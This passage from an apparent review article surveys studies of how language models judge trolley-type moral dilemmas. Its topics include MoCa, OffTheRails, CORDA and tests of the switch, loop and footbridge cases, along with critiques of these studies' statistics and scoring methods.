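| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63 | 25 |
| December 2022, moral advisor | 72 | 17 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 |
| May 2023, moral advisor, with argument | 75 | 18 |
| May 2023, moral advisor, no argument | 78 | 19 |

Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that settles it and find reasons for following it afterwards.

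In the 2025 paper, Krügel and colleagues report that ChatGPT now reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. That makes the influence they measured less likely in this case, though they warn that a chatbot may fail to recognise less famous dilemmas. The change also complicates research on models' verdicts, because a researcher has to require a yes or a no from a model that declines to take sides, and the forced answer may not match any advice the model would give an ordinary user.

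### MoCa's stories and coded features

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, went beyond the two famous cases. They took 62 moral stories from four papers in psychology and cognitive science, where researchers had written them to vary particular features. Participants from the United States and Britain supplied 25 yes-or-no answers per story about whether the act was morally permissible. (MoCa also has 144 stories about what caused an event, which do not bear on the trolley cases.)

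The stories have labels for five factors. *Causal role* separates harm as a means from harm as a side effect. *Personal force* separates direct involvement in the harm, such as pushing someone, from indirect involvement, such as using a device. This definition is looser than that of Greene and colleagues, who require the force to come from the agent's own muscles. The other labels record whether the victim would have died anyway, whether the agent also benefits, and whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victims.

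In one story, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that would kill him and the other people in a building. The agent can save the others by killing him. The killing is a means of saving them and requires personal force, which would normally make it less acceptable to people, but the teenager would have died anyway, which would normally make it more acceptable.

### Agreement with people

Nie and colleagues first compared verdicts story by story. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60 percent of people answered yes, "no" if fewer than 40 percent did, and "ambiguous" in between. This gave 23 yes stories, 10 no stories and 29 ambiguous ones. They sorted the models' answers into the same three categories. For older models that completed text, they used the probability of a yes. Chat models gave one answer per story, and "not sure" counted as ambiguous.

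The table gives the share of matching labels for a selection of models, along with their AUC, which leaves out the ambiguous stories. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of yes to a randomly chosen yes story than to a randomly chosen no story. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Nie and colleagues warn against comparing chat models with text-completion models, because the researchers obtained the two groups' answers differently.

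| Model | Type | Agreement (percent) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chat | 41.9 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | Chat | 40.3 | 0.65 |
| Claude v1 | Chat | 37.1 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-v2 | Completion | 32.3 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 curie | Completion | 26.6 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-v3 | Completion | 20.2 | 0.61 |
| Delphi | Moral judgment | 22.6 | not given |

GPT-4 had the highest score, 41.9 percent, but answering "not sure" to every story would have scored 46.8 percent by matching all 29 ambiguous ones. Always answering "yes" would have scored 37.1 percent, the same as Claude v1. A chat model that never said "not sure" could score at most 53.2 percent, even if it matched every clear majority. GPT-4's AUC of 0.74 is better evidence that it could tell acts people accepted from acts they rejected, though it is based on only 33 stories.

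The human labels are uncertain too. If the wider population were evenly split on a story, a sample of 25 people would still produce a yes or no label about 23 percent of the time.

A model's agreement score can rise without its judgment becoming more human-like. Nie and colleagues used a program to search for instructions that would bring GPT-3.5 davinci-v2's answers closer to people's. The best one it found was "James is a consequentialist", meaning that James judges acts by their results. Agreement rose from 32.3 to 40.4 percent, but AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The instruction probably made the model answer yes more often, which raises agreement because the stories where people said yes outnumber those where they said no by more than two to one.

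A model that scores high on both measures could still use a different rule from people. Imagine a test with ten stories. In four, the agent pushes someone into the path of a threat to block it. In another four, the agent diverts a threat and someone dies as a side effect. In the last two, the agent drops someone through a trapdoor to block the threat. Suppose most people reject only the pushes. A model that ignored force and rejected every use of a person as a means would still agree with them on eight of the ten stories, because every push also uses someone as a means.

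### The average marginal component effect

To look for such differences, Nie and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the average change in a verdict when one feature of a story is changed. They estimated it by comparing the average answer to stories that have a feature with the average answer to stories that lack it:

Δ(j) = [Σ T(j,k) · Y(n,k)] ÷ [Σ T(j,k)] − [Σ (1 − T(j,k)) · Y(n,k)] ÷ [Σ (1 − T(j,k))]

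Each sum runs over every answer *n* to every story *k* labelled for factor *j*. Y(n,k) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, or the probability of a yes when a model supplies one. T(j,k) is 1 if the story has one value of the factor, such as "side effect", and 0 if it has the other, such as "means". (The formula printed in the paper also sums over all the factors, which would give every factor the same result, but the example described there uses the version above.)

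Here is an invented example with four stories and the same number of answers to each.

| Story | Causal role | Personal force | Yes answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Means | Yes | 30 |
| B | Means | No | 60 |
| C | Side effect | No | 70 |
| D | Side effect | No | 80 |

The side-effect stories average 75 percent and the means stories average 45 percent, so the estimated effect of making the harm a side effect is 30 percentage points. But story A, one of the means stories, also involves a push. Among the three stories without force, the difference is only 15 points (75 minus 60), so half of the apparent effect of causal role comes from the push.

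A simple difference in averages isolates the effect of one feature only if the other features are balanced across the two groups. In most studies that use this method, a computer balances them by assigning features at random. Nie and colleagues used existing stories instead. They argue that stories from many papers with different aims should have a more or less random mix of features, but concede that their selection may have biased the estimates. The argument is weaker for the moral stories, which come from only four papers, than for the causal ones.

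### Results for means and personal force

Nie and colleagues present the sizes of the effects in charts and describe only their direction in the text. The table summarises those descriptions.

| Factor | Usual human tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Means or side effect | Accept side effects more | No clear preference for side effects in any model |
| Personal force | Accept force less | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
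| Harm inevitable or avoidable | Accept inevitable harm more | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 showed this far more strongly than other models |
| Agent benefits or only others do | Accept more when the agent benefits | Claude v1 and two small GPT-3 models leaned the same way; ChatGPT, GPT-4 and davinci-v3 leaned the other way |
| Act on the threat or on the victims | Prefer acting on the threat | GPT-4 seemed to lean this way, but its confidence interval left this unclear |

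On this evidence, the verdicts of ChatGPT and GPT-4 fit a rule about force better than a rule about means. A rule about force would be enough to produce a gap between the switch and footbridge cases, and it would predict that the models accept acting in both the loop and trapdoor cases. Human judgments show a similar pattern. Replacing a lever with a push changes them a good deal, while using someone as a means matters less when no force is involved.

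Nie and colleagues treat an effect as inconclusive when its confidence interval includes zero, so their finding of no clear preference doesn't show that causal role had no effect. For a separate test, they list 48 labelled passages about causal role, 30 of one kind and 18 of the other. If a chat model gave one answer to each of 48 such stories and said yes to about half, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the two kinds would be about 29 percentage points. Feltz and May estimate that the human effect without contact is only about 15 points, so a test of this size could miss an effect just as large in a model.

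Some models may also have failed to recognise the distinction. In the separate test, Nie and colleagues gave three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models a few examples and asked them to label passages. The best of the three on force, davinci-v2, was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always giving the same label. On causal role it scored only 57.9 percent, below the 62.5 percent from always choosing the more common label. However, a model might respond to a feature it cannot name, as people often do with means and side effects, and this test did not include GPT-4.

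Nie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its verdicts on ten moral stories where it had disagreed with people. They found no case in which it got the facts wrong, so misreading the stories doesn't seem to explain the disagreements. From the explanations, they concluded that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude v1 tended to apply fixed principles whatever the circumstances, and often preferred not to act even when acting would save more people. This might be omission bias, but the sample was small, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

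### What the stories could not separate

Some of MoCa's source stories change several features at once. One pair, from dilemmas published by Julia Christensen and colleagues in 2014, is about a burning building. In one version the harm is personal and serves as a means, and in the other it is impersonal and accidental. People's average ratings were 3.40 and 5.28, but the pair can't show how much of the difference comes from force and how much from causal role. Averaging over many stories helps only if other stories vary the two features separately, and few of the 62 stories do. The analysis also estimates each factor separately, so it doesn't test whether force matters more when the harm is a means.

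The stories may also have been in the models' training data. All the stories came from published papers, some of which print people's ratings alongside the text. If GPT-4 had memorized every story and its rating, its agreement score would probably have been higher than 42 percent, but a model could still have memorized the best-known trolley cases and judged the rest in some other way.

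## Means and side effects in newly written dilemmas

A language model that has memorized the usual answers to the switch and footbridge cases will accept the diversion and reject the push, whether or not it can tell a means from a side effect. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five newer models 100 moral scenarios, and all five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, called the switch diversion permissible. Madur thinks the classic trolley cases were almost certainly in all five models' training data, and had no clean way to separate a memorized answer from a reasoned one.

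Newly written stories have no famous answer for a model to repeat, so researchers can use them to test whether it judges harm more harshly as a means than as a side effect. Lightly rewording an old story is a weaker test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models can match people on scenarios close to their training data and still miss a small change that alters the meaning. The new stories also need matched versions that differ in a single feature. MoCa mostly lacked such versions because Nie and colleagues collected stories that psychologists had already published.

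### Causal graphs as story templates

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write matched stories in bulk. They named the collection OffTheRails. Each story starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and the graph has one of two shapes:

- Means (a chain): action → harm → good result.
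- Side effect (a common cause): harm ← action → good result.

In the chain, preventing the harm would also prevent the good result, but in the common-cause graph it would not. Thomson's test of the vanished victim makes the same distinction, but the graphs apply to any harm, not just to a death on a track.

The stories vary two other factors. The harm is either *evitable*, meaning it depends on what the agent does, or *inevitable*, meaning some outside cause would bring it about anyway. The agent either causes the harm or fails to stop someone else from causing it. Three factors with two options each give eight versions of each scenario, so 50 scenarios give 400 test items.

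In one scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park. In the means version, improving the park's facilities requires temporarily depriving residents of a place they love, which inconveniences and disappoints them. When the harm is avoidable, the residents keep their park if Noor does nothing, and when it is inevitable, a city construction mandate would take the park from them anyway. In the omission version, Noor's colleague has the opportunity to renovate the park, and Noor doesn't prevent it.

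A side-effect version has to keep the renovation and the better facilities but make the harm a separate result. In an example that is not from the benchmark, the park might stay open during the work while the noise spoils the residents' afternoons there. The noise does nothing to improve the facilities, so it belongs on its own branch of the graph.

The means version is not a clear case of harm used as a means. If all the residents had moved away the day before, the renovation would have improved the facilities just as well, so by Thomson's test their disappointment is not a means to anything, though closing the park may be a necessary step. The story resembles the one in which Joe pushes a man aside to reach a switch. Greene and colleagues counted that harm as intended, although the man's fall saved nobody.

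The means version also contains the words "as a means to", so a reader might rate it lower because of that phrase, without working out what causes what. This matters more for language models than for people, because a model's training data probably includes the phrase many times in philosophical writing about wrongdoing.

### Ratings from people and from two models

Fränken and colleagues first checked that the harms in the means and side-effect stories were about equally bad. If the means stories had contained worse harms, people would have rated them lower for that reason alone. Eighty participants rated the harms and the good results in ten scenarios on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), and their ratings showed no credible difference between the two versions.

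Another 100 people then judged the milder versions of the same ten scenarios. Each person read 16 stories, which gave 20 ratings for each of the 80 stories. They rated how permissible the agent's behaviour was and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. The table gives the differences in average rating, with 95 percent credible intervals in brackets. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference.

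| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged harm as a means to be less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect, consistent with the doctrine of double effect. But the effect on permissibility was small, and whether the harm was avoidable mattered more than two and a half times as much.

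The intention ratings fit the doctrine less well. A city mandate that would have closed the park anyway is not evidence of Noor's aims, yet this kind of change affected the intention ratings more than the difference between means and side effect did. People may partly infer a bad intention from behaviour they already disapprove of. Across the 80 items, the stories that people rated less permissible also tended to get higher intention ratings.

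GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both released in 2023, rated the same items. Fränken and colleagues sampled 20 answers per item from GPT-4 and five from Claude. Both models gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Neither model's permissibility ratings differed clearly between acting and failing to act.

Both models' ratings correlated positively with people's, though less strongly for intention than for permissibility. The models often avoided the intention question by giving a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating, which left little variation to compare. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 for permissibility and 0.30 for intention. Fränken and colleagues give exact contrasts only for people, so it is unclear whether the distinction between means and side effects changed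 the models' ratings more or less than people's.

MoCa found no model that clearly preferred side effects, but it was small enough to miss an effect as large as the human one, so its finding is compatible with the GPT-4 result. OffTheRails is the better evidence because its stories were new and people rated the harms as equally bad. It suggests that GPT-4 treated harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect even when it had no famous answer to recall, unless the wording alone produced the difference.

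### Problems with the generated stories

Fränken and colleagues left severe harms out of the main experiment because in their earlier work severe harm had obscured the other effects. Their findings therefore cover harms like a closed park rather than deaths. Yet severity can't be the whole explanation, because people do distinguish means from side effects in trolley cases, where the harm is a death.

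The ratings from the first experiment suggest another explanation. Fränken and colleagues had told GPT-4 to pair severe harms with very good results and mild harms with mildly good ones. The severe harms were rated 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, but the good results paired with them were rated only 0.69 points better. The severe stories therefore had a worse balance of good and harm, and people may have rejected them for that reason, whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

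GPT-4 also did not reliably keep the means and side-effect versions of a story distinct when it had to write both in the same reply. Fränken and colleagues therefore requested each version separately and supervised that stage, then let GPT-4 fill in the other two factors on its own. As a result, the two versions of a scenario can differ in ways besides their causal structure, such as who suffers or how the story describes the benefit. Equal average ratings for the harms do not rule out every such difference. With only ten scenarios, a few badly matched pairs could produce a difference of 0.09.

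It is also odd that GPT-4's ratings reflected a distinction that it could not reliably write into a story. People show something similar when they judge means and side effects differently but can't explain why. But GPT-4 may simply have been responding to the phrase "as a means to", and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A version of the benchmark that described the same events without the phrase would help. It would also be better to have another model or a person write the stories, since here GPT-4 judged its own work.

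Fränken and colleagues also predicted that people would rate actions as less permissible than omissions, and they report no credible effect. But the interval in their table, 0.02 to 0.15, excludes zero. By the standard they set for their predictions, people rated actions as slightly *more* permissible than omissions. This effect is almost as large as the means effect. In Cushman and colleagues' experiment, the difference between action and omission was the largest of the three effects and went in the expected direction.

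The design of the omission stories probably explains the reversal. In the omission version, Noor lets another person act, whereas a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets a trolley take its course. Fränken and colleagues suggest that the other person's involvement changes people's intuitions. They also point out that readers may assume someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which blurs the contrast between evitable and inevitable harm. The means effect of 0.09 also calls for some caution if a quirk of the template can shift ratings by 0.08.

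### Later tests of single features

Most later work with new stories has looked at other features. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) took some of its stories from OffTheRails but used them to compare how much moral skill people saw in answers from models and from other people. *OMIT the Action* (2026) returned to omission bias, using scenarios sorted by type of moral conflict, each with an action version and an omission version. It used prompts based on philosophical viewpoints to find contested scenarios, then tested the models without those prompts.

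Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a much larger test of single changes. They started with 680 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, had GPT-4o rewrite them with one feature changed at a time, and kept 302 of the dilemmas after checking the rewrites by hand. One rewrite spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader, and the third rewrite makes the hostages the agent's family.

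Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with three wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the change in relationship had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). For most models, explicit benefits had the largest effect. Models that agreed closely with people on the original dilemmas did not always react to the changes as people did.

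None of these changes turned a side effect into a means or added bodily force. The study's method is still sensitive enough to detect an effect the size of the human means effect in Feltz and May's pooled data, since most of the shifts Sauter and Schirmer detected were no larger than that.

Two other studies kept the trade of one life for five and changed how the death comes about. For *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 trolley stories that differ only in the switching mechanism, from a lever or a crowbar to bribing a bystander. Another 16 kept the lever and changed who was on the tracks. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 stories, advised against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. Dasdan and colleagues kept only one answer per story, so they cannot separate the effect of a mechanism from chance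 variation between runs.

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, compared the switch and footbridge cases with a lifeboat case and a transplant case. All ten of their models pulled the lever in more than 90 percent of runs. Nine of the ten refused to push in more than half of runs, even when the instructions put minimising harm to people first. With the same instructions, the models were even less willing to throw someone off a lifeboat or kill a patient for his organs. So these models don't decide by the death toll alone, but the four cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters. The lifeboat and transplant cases are well known too, so the models may have read about them.

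### The one benchmark that crosses force with means

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the design of the human experiments. It used 23 dilemmas in eight versions each, crossing three factors: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. Six models that accept both text and images answered yes or no to questions such as "Will you turn the car?" None of the six is among the leading models of late 2026.

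With text alone, making the harm a means generally made the models less willing to act. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, Yang and colleagues report a change of −0.42 in the natural logarithm of the odds of acting, which multiplies the odds by about 0.66. A model that acted in 80 percent of side-effect stories would then act in about 72 percent of means stories. For people, Feltz and May's figures imply a fall from 80 to about 65 percent. The effect was not statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini.

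The effect also depended on whether the models received the story as text or as a picture. Yang and colleagues drew each dilemma as a scene from a simple video game, with the text inside the picture. When LLaMA-3.2-90B described the picture, copied out its text and answered from those, the effect shrank from −0.42 to −0.24. When it answered directly from the picture, the effect was +0.06. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were −0.02 and +0.15. The causal structure was the same each time, so whatever made LLaMA-3.2-90B more reluctant to use someone as a means in text did not carry over to pictures.

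These dilemmas resemble the human experiments only loosely. Only ten of the 23 weigh harm to some people against harm to others, including the trolley, footbridge, lifeboat and transplant cases. The rest are about things like hiring, cheating and washing hands before a meal. In this part of the benchmark, the numbers on the two sides are equal, so acting does not save more lives than it takes.

Yang and colleagues also apply the label "personal force" very loosely. They count pulling a passenger out of a lifeboat, as Greene and colleagues would, but they also count phoning the parents of a friend who is self-harming. We can learn little about the effect of force from the agent's own muscles by averaging over such stories.

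The eight versions could still have shown whether force matters more when the harm is a means, as it does for Western participants. Yang and colleagues included force and its interactions with the other two factors in their statistical analysis, but they report results only for means and self-benefit. They chose only statistically significant effects to analyse and display, so force may have had no detectable effect, but they do not say so. None of the other tests with new stories crosses force with means, so there is no published result to compare with the interaction found in Western participants.

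## Whether current models follow death counts or the manner of harm

A model that only counts deaths will endorse both diverting the trolley and pushing the man. If a model accepts the first and rejects the second, it can't be relying on the stated death toll alone, whatever else causes the difference. These two cases are therefore enough to test for that rule, even if the model has read about them many times.

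Most of the models that researchers have tested since 2025 approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man off the footbridge. Their verdicts also depend on the number of lives at stake, not only on the manner of harm.

### Eight models and two verdicts

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put both cases to models from eight companies. They asked each model to analyse the dilemma, pressed it for a clear choice if it hadn't made one, and recorded "no choice" if it still declined. The table gives the verdicts and the researchers' short summaries of the models' reasons.

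| Model | Lever | Reason | Push | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | Minimises total harm | No | Direct, intentional killing |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | Minimises suffering | No | Uses a person as an instrument |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Maximises well-being | Yes | Same numerical outcome |
| Grok 4 | Yes | Analogy with public risks | No | Equivalent to murder |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | Minimises harm | No | One should not actively kill |
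| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | Five outnumber one | No | Direct killing is impermissible |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro (Perplexity) | Yes | Minimises overall harm | No | Intentional killing |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | No choice | Declined to decide | No choice | Declined to decide |

Seven of the eight commercial products endorsed pulling the lever, and one endorsed the push. If a refusal to choose counts as not endorsing, the gap is 75 percentage points, almost the same as the 73 points that Feltz and May give as typical for people. The match means little because the eight products are not a sample of any larger population. Neuman and colleagues recommend that later work repeat each prompt in fresh conversations, because a single answer can depend on sampling and wording.

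Six models therefore gave answers that counting deaths alone would not produce. Gemini's answers fit counting deaths, as does the reason it gave for pushing. It also wrote that it could not reproduce the emotional weight people attach to the act.

The reasons models give for pulling the lever poorly predict how they judge the push. Of the six models that rejected the push, five had justified pulling the lever by the harm it avoids or the number of people it saves, which would also justify the push. In the footbridge case, their answers instead cited a rule about killing.

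Neuman and colleagues interpret the change as a response to personal force and intention, but this pair of cases can't separate the effect of force from the effect of using the man's body. The models' stated reasons don't settle the matter either. Only Claude's reason is clearly about using a person as a means. Llama's reason, that one should not actively kill, also applies to pulling the lever, which Llama had endorsed. Because it doesn't distinguish the two cases, it would also fail the standard that Cushman and colleagues applied to people's explanations. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's objections to "direct" killing could refer to force, contact, or the lack of a machine between agent and victim. Neuman and colleagues treat all these reasons as features of the generated text, not as hidden causes of the verdict.

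The same eight models were much more willing to choose a victim in a dilemma where a lifeboat can save only eight of its nine occupants and the model has to say who stays behind. All eight, including Mistral, named someone, so they don't refuse every choice that leads to a particular person's death. Most picked a talented artist or an elderly grandmother. The dilemma assumes that one person will die, and nobody has to be pushed or used to save the rest.

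All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Published footbridge tests appear to cover only models released by about April 2026. Madur gave 100 scenarios, including the footbridge case, to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, and expected them to disagree about the footbridge. Without extended reasoning, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios, but that total doesn't show how any of them judged the push.

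### The loop case in three small models

The loop case can help separate means from force, because the death is a means but the agent never pushes or touches the victim. If force or contact produces the switch–footbridge gap, a model should accept the loop diversion about as often as the ordinary one.

In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave the switch, loop and footbridge cases to three small open models (LLaMA-3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). They told each model to take on the identity of a person of a given age, gender and nationality, "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". The 852 personas covered every combination of 71 ages, two genders and six nationalities. Native speakers translated the prompts into the language of each nationality. Another language model read each answer and recorded whether the persona had intervened.

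Hatemo and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of visitors to the self-driving-car website that supplied Awad and colleagues' data. For each of six nationalities, they report the difference between each model's rate and the human rate. Adding these differences to the human rates and averaging over the nationalities gives the percentages below.

| Respondents | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Switch–footbridge gap |
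|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.6 | 78.1 | 48.4 | 37.2 |
| LLaMA | 89.0 | 84.3 | 55.1 | 33.9 |
| Mistral | 84.9 | 89.4 | 66.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen | 47.3 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 11.8 |

For LLaMA and Mistral, the loop rate is close to the switch rate and exceeds the footbridge rate by 29 and 23 points, respectively. Under a strict ban on using a death as a means, the loop rate would instead be close to the footbridge rate. The results fit a rule about force or contact better, and LLaMA's averages are close to people's in all three cases.

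They would also fit Thomson's view that redirecting a threat is different from toppling a man into its path. Hatemo and colleagues did not include the trapdoor case, the only one that could distinguish that view from a rule about force.

Qwen's results fit none of these principles. It accepted the loop diversion 30 percentage points more often than the ordinary diversion, although the loop case is the ordinary case with an added moral objection. Most of the difference comes from three languages. Qwen pulled the lever in the ordinary switch case for only 20 percent of French personas, 21 percent of Brazilian ones and 31 percent of Spanish ones, but for 80 percent of American ones. A translation problem or a quirk of the model in those languages seems a more likely explanation than a moral view. The paper also prints a French footbridge prompt as its example of a French switch prompt. If the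 models had received that prompt in the switch case, their French rates for the two cases should match. The rates nearly match for Qwen, at 20 and 17 percent, but are far apart for Mistral, at 64 and 29 percent, so the mistake is probably only in the printed example.

The averages also hide large differences between personas. Mistral endorsed intervention for 91 percent of Brazilian personas in all three cases, as a model that mostly counts lives would. For American personas, it endorsed the diversion 95 percent of the time and the push 61 percent. Across the six nationalities, Mistral's gap between the diversion and the push ranges from about zero to 35 points, while the human gap ranges only from about 30 to 44. The language changed along with the nationality, so either could explain the differences.

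A model playing a stereotyped French pensioner is also predicting what such a person would say, which may differ from the verdict it would give without a persona. The prompts also make recall more likely, because the English switch prompt calls the situation "the trolley problem" and the French footbridge prompt uses the case's traditional name, the fat man problem. The loop results are therefore modest evidence, from models now two generations old, that using a death as a means affects models' verdicts less than how the agent causes the death.

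Models from the same company can also respond differently. Mistral's small model endorsed the push more often than the other two, but Mistral Medium 3.1 did not choose an option when Neuman and colleagues tested it.

### Models under orders to minimise harm

When a model rejects the push in an ordinary test, it is applying a standard that the prompt didn't specify. Singh and colleagues told models which standard to use, so they could check whether the models would count lives when instructed to.

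The CORDA benchmark contains 90 dilemmas in six groups of 15, including trolley cases, medical cases and choices between people, animals and robots. Each prompt describes a situation, states what will happen if nobody acts, and lists the possible actions in random order. Half of the conditions add a ranked list of rules that the model must follow strictly. The Utility list puts minimising harm to people first, followed by animals and then robots. The Dual-Process list ranks a ban on direct physical harm to people above minimising the number harmed. Two other lists add a rule about harm to the agent. Every model answered each version once at a setting that always takes the most probable continuation, and ten times with random sampling.

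The ten models came from seven companies and had about 4 to 26 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. They included Gemma 4 26B, Mistral Small 24B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The Utility list explicitly tells models to minimise harm to people, which requires the push in the footbridge case. Nine of the ten models still left the man alone in more than half of their runs. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90 percent of runs, so the gap between the two cases was more than 40 percentage points for those nine. This is harder to reconcile with death-counting than a refusal to push in an ordinary test, because here the models had been told to minimise harm.

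With the same list, the models were much less willing to act in the lifeboat and transplant cases. Singh and colleagues report that models comply less as the act becomes more direct and physically close.

An explanation based only on means doesn't fit the lifeboat result well. By Thomson's test, the person thrown overboard is not a means, because the others need only his absence and would be just as safe if he had vanished beforehand. But throwing him takes force and contact. The transplant, by contrast, uses the patient and also breaks a doctor's duty to him, so the gradient isn't simply one of force.

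Singh and colleagues scored every refusal, and every reply their software could not read, as the outcome of doing nothing. A model that declined to discuss killing would get the same score as one that considered the push and rejected it. This probably changes little for nine of the ten models, since they refused fewer than 2.6 percent of prompts. That rate is an average over 90 dilemmas, so refusals could be concentrated in the footbridge case, but they would have to make up a very large share of the replies there to account for inaction in most runs.

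The exception is GPT-OSS 20B, which refused 19 percent of all prompts and 28.9 percent of the medical ones. Some of its inaction in the transplant case may therefore come from refusals rather than decisions not to act. In the switch case, it pulled the lever in more than 90 percent of runs, so it can't have refused often there.

### A scoring problem in CORDA

Singh and colleagues also report that, when given no list of rules, nine of the ten models behaved most like followers of the Dual-Process list. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, scored highest on the Utility list. This finding is weaker evidence than the raw rates of pulling and pushing because of how the scores work.

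A model's score on a list is a weighted average of how well it satisfies each rule:

M = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here M₁ is the model's score on the top rule, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is that rule's weight. The lowest rule has a weight of 1, and every other rule weighs more than all the rules below it combined. In the simplest setting, a list of two rules has weights of 2 and 1.

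A model with no moral priorities can look as if it follows a Dual-Process list. In an invented dilemma where neither option involves direct physical harm, a model that chooses by coin toss always obeys the ban on direct harm and minimises deaths half the time. It scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83, on a Dual-Process list with those two rules, but only 0.5 on a Utility list with just the rule about deaths. Singh and colleagues warn that scores on different lists are not comparable, yet their claim about default behaviour depends on comparing them.

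Their figures on obedience are also hard to reconcile. They call a dilemma "correctable" when a model chose the wrong action by the list's standard without instructions and the right one with them. Between 47 and 60 percent of dilemmas were correctable, depending on the model. But the instructions raised the models' average scores by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very little if about half of the choices improved.

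Some answers fit neither counting deaths nor an aversion to force. In one dilemma, a fire threatens four prototype robots, and the agent can save them by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Command-R 7B was instructed to treat harm to humans as the first concern, but it chose to push, on the grounds that the robots could help rescue people in future. The model therefore has no stable objection to pushing, and small models may reach other verdicts just as haphazardly.

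Singh and colleagues attribute the models' reluctance to safety training, but they did not test this. They also caution that larger models may behave differently. The reversal between the two cases, at least, also appears in the verdicts that Neuman and colleagues collected from larger models.

### A choice between saving three and saving five

All the tests so far use the same numbers in both cases. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) included a question in which counting lives and avoiding the push lead to different actions. They gave 12 dilemmas to ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taken from earlier studies of Iranian students who spoke Persian and at least one other language.

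In one question, the agent can push a large stranger off a footbridge to save five workers, flip a switch that kills one worker but saves three others, or do nothing. As described, the push and the switch each kill one person, but the push saves more people. Both models chose the switch. Among the students, 27 percent chose the push, 34 percent the switch and 39 percent inaction.

When a separate question offered only the push and inaction, both models refused to push, as did 64 percent of the people. In the three-way question, however, the models were willing to sacrifice someone by using the switch, even though the push would have saved more people, so they did not object to sacrifice in general.

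But this evidence is thin because it comes from two chatbots at their default settings. Barabadi and colleagues also tested the newer ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the dilemmas, ChatGPT's choices matched its predecessor's 82.4 percent of the time, and Claude's matched 70.6 percent of the time. They don't say whether the trolley answers were among those that changed.

Ratings from the same study show a similar preference outside the trolley cases. In one hospital dilemma, the agent can take the organs of a comatose patient to save five people. Another option is to save five badly injured patients by moving them into intensive care, which displaces an elderly woman, who then dies. Both options save five people and leave one dead, but only the organ removal uses the person who dies to save the others. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT rated the organ removal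 1 and the transfer 4, and Claude rated them 2 and 5.

Both models also gave the lowest rating, 1, to doing nothing in this dilemma. ChatGPT thus rated taking the organs and letting the five die as equally bad. A yes-or-no test would hide this, because researchers tend to count a "no" to the push as support for standing by, even though the model might also rate standing by as wrong if asked.

### When the number of lives changes

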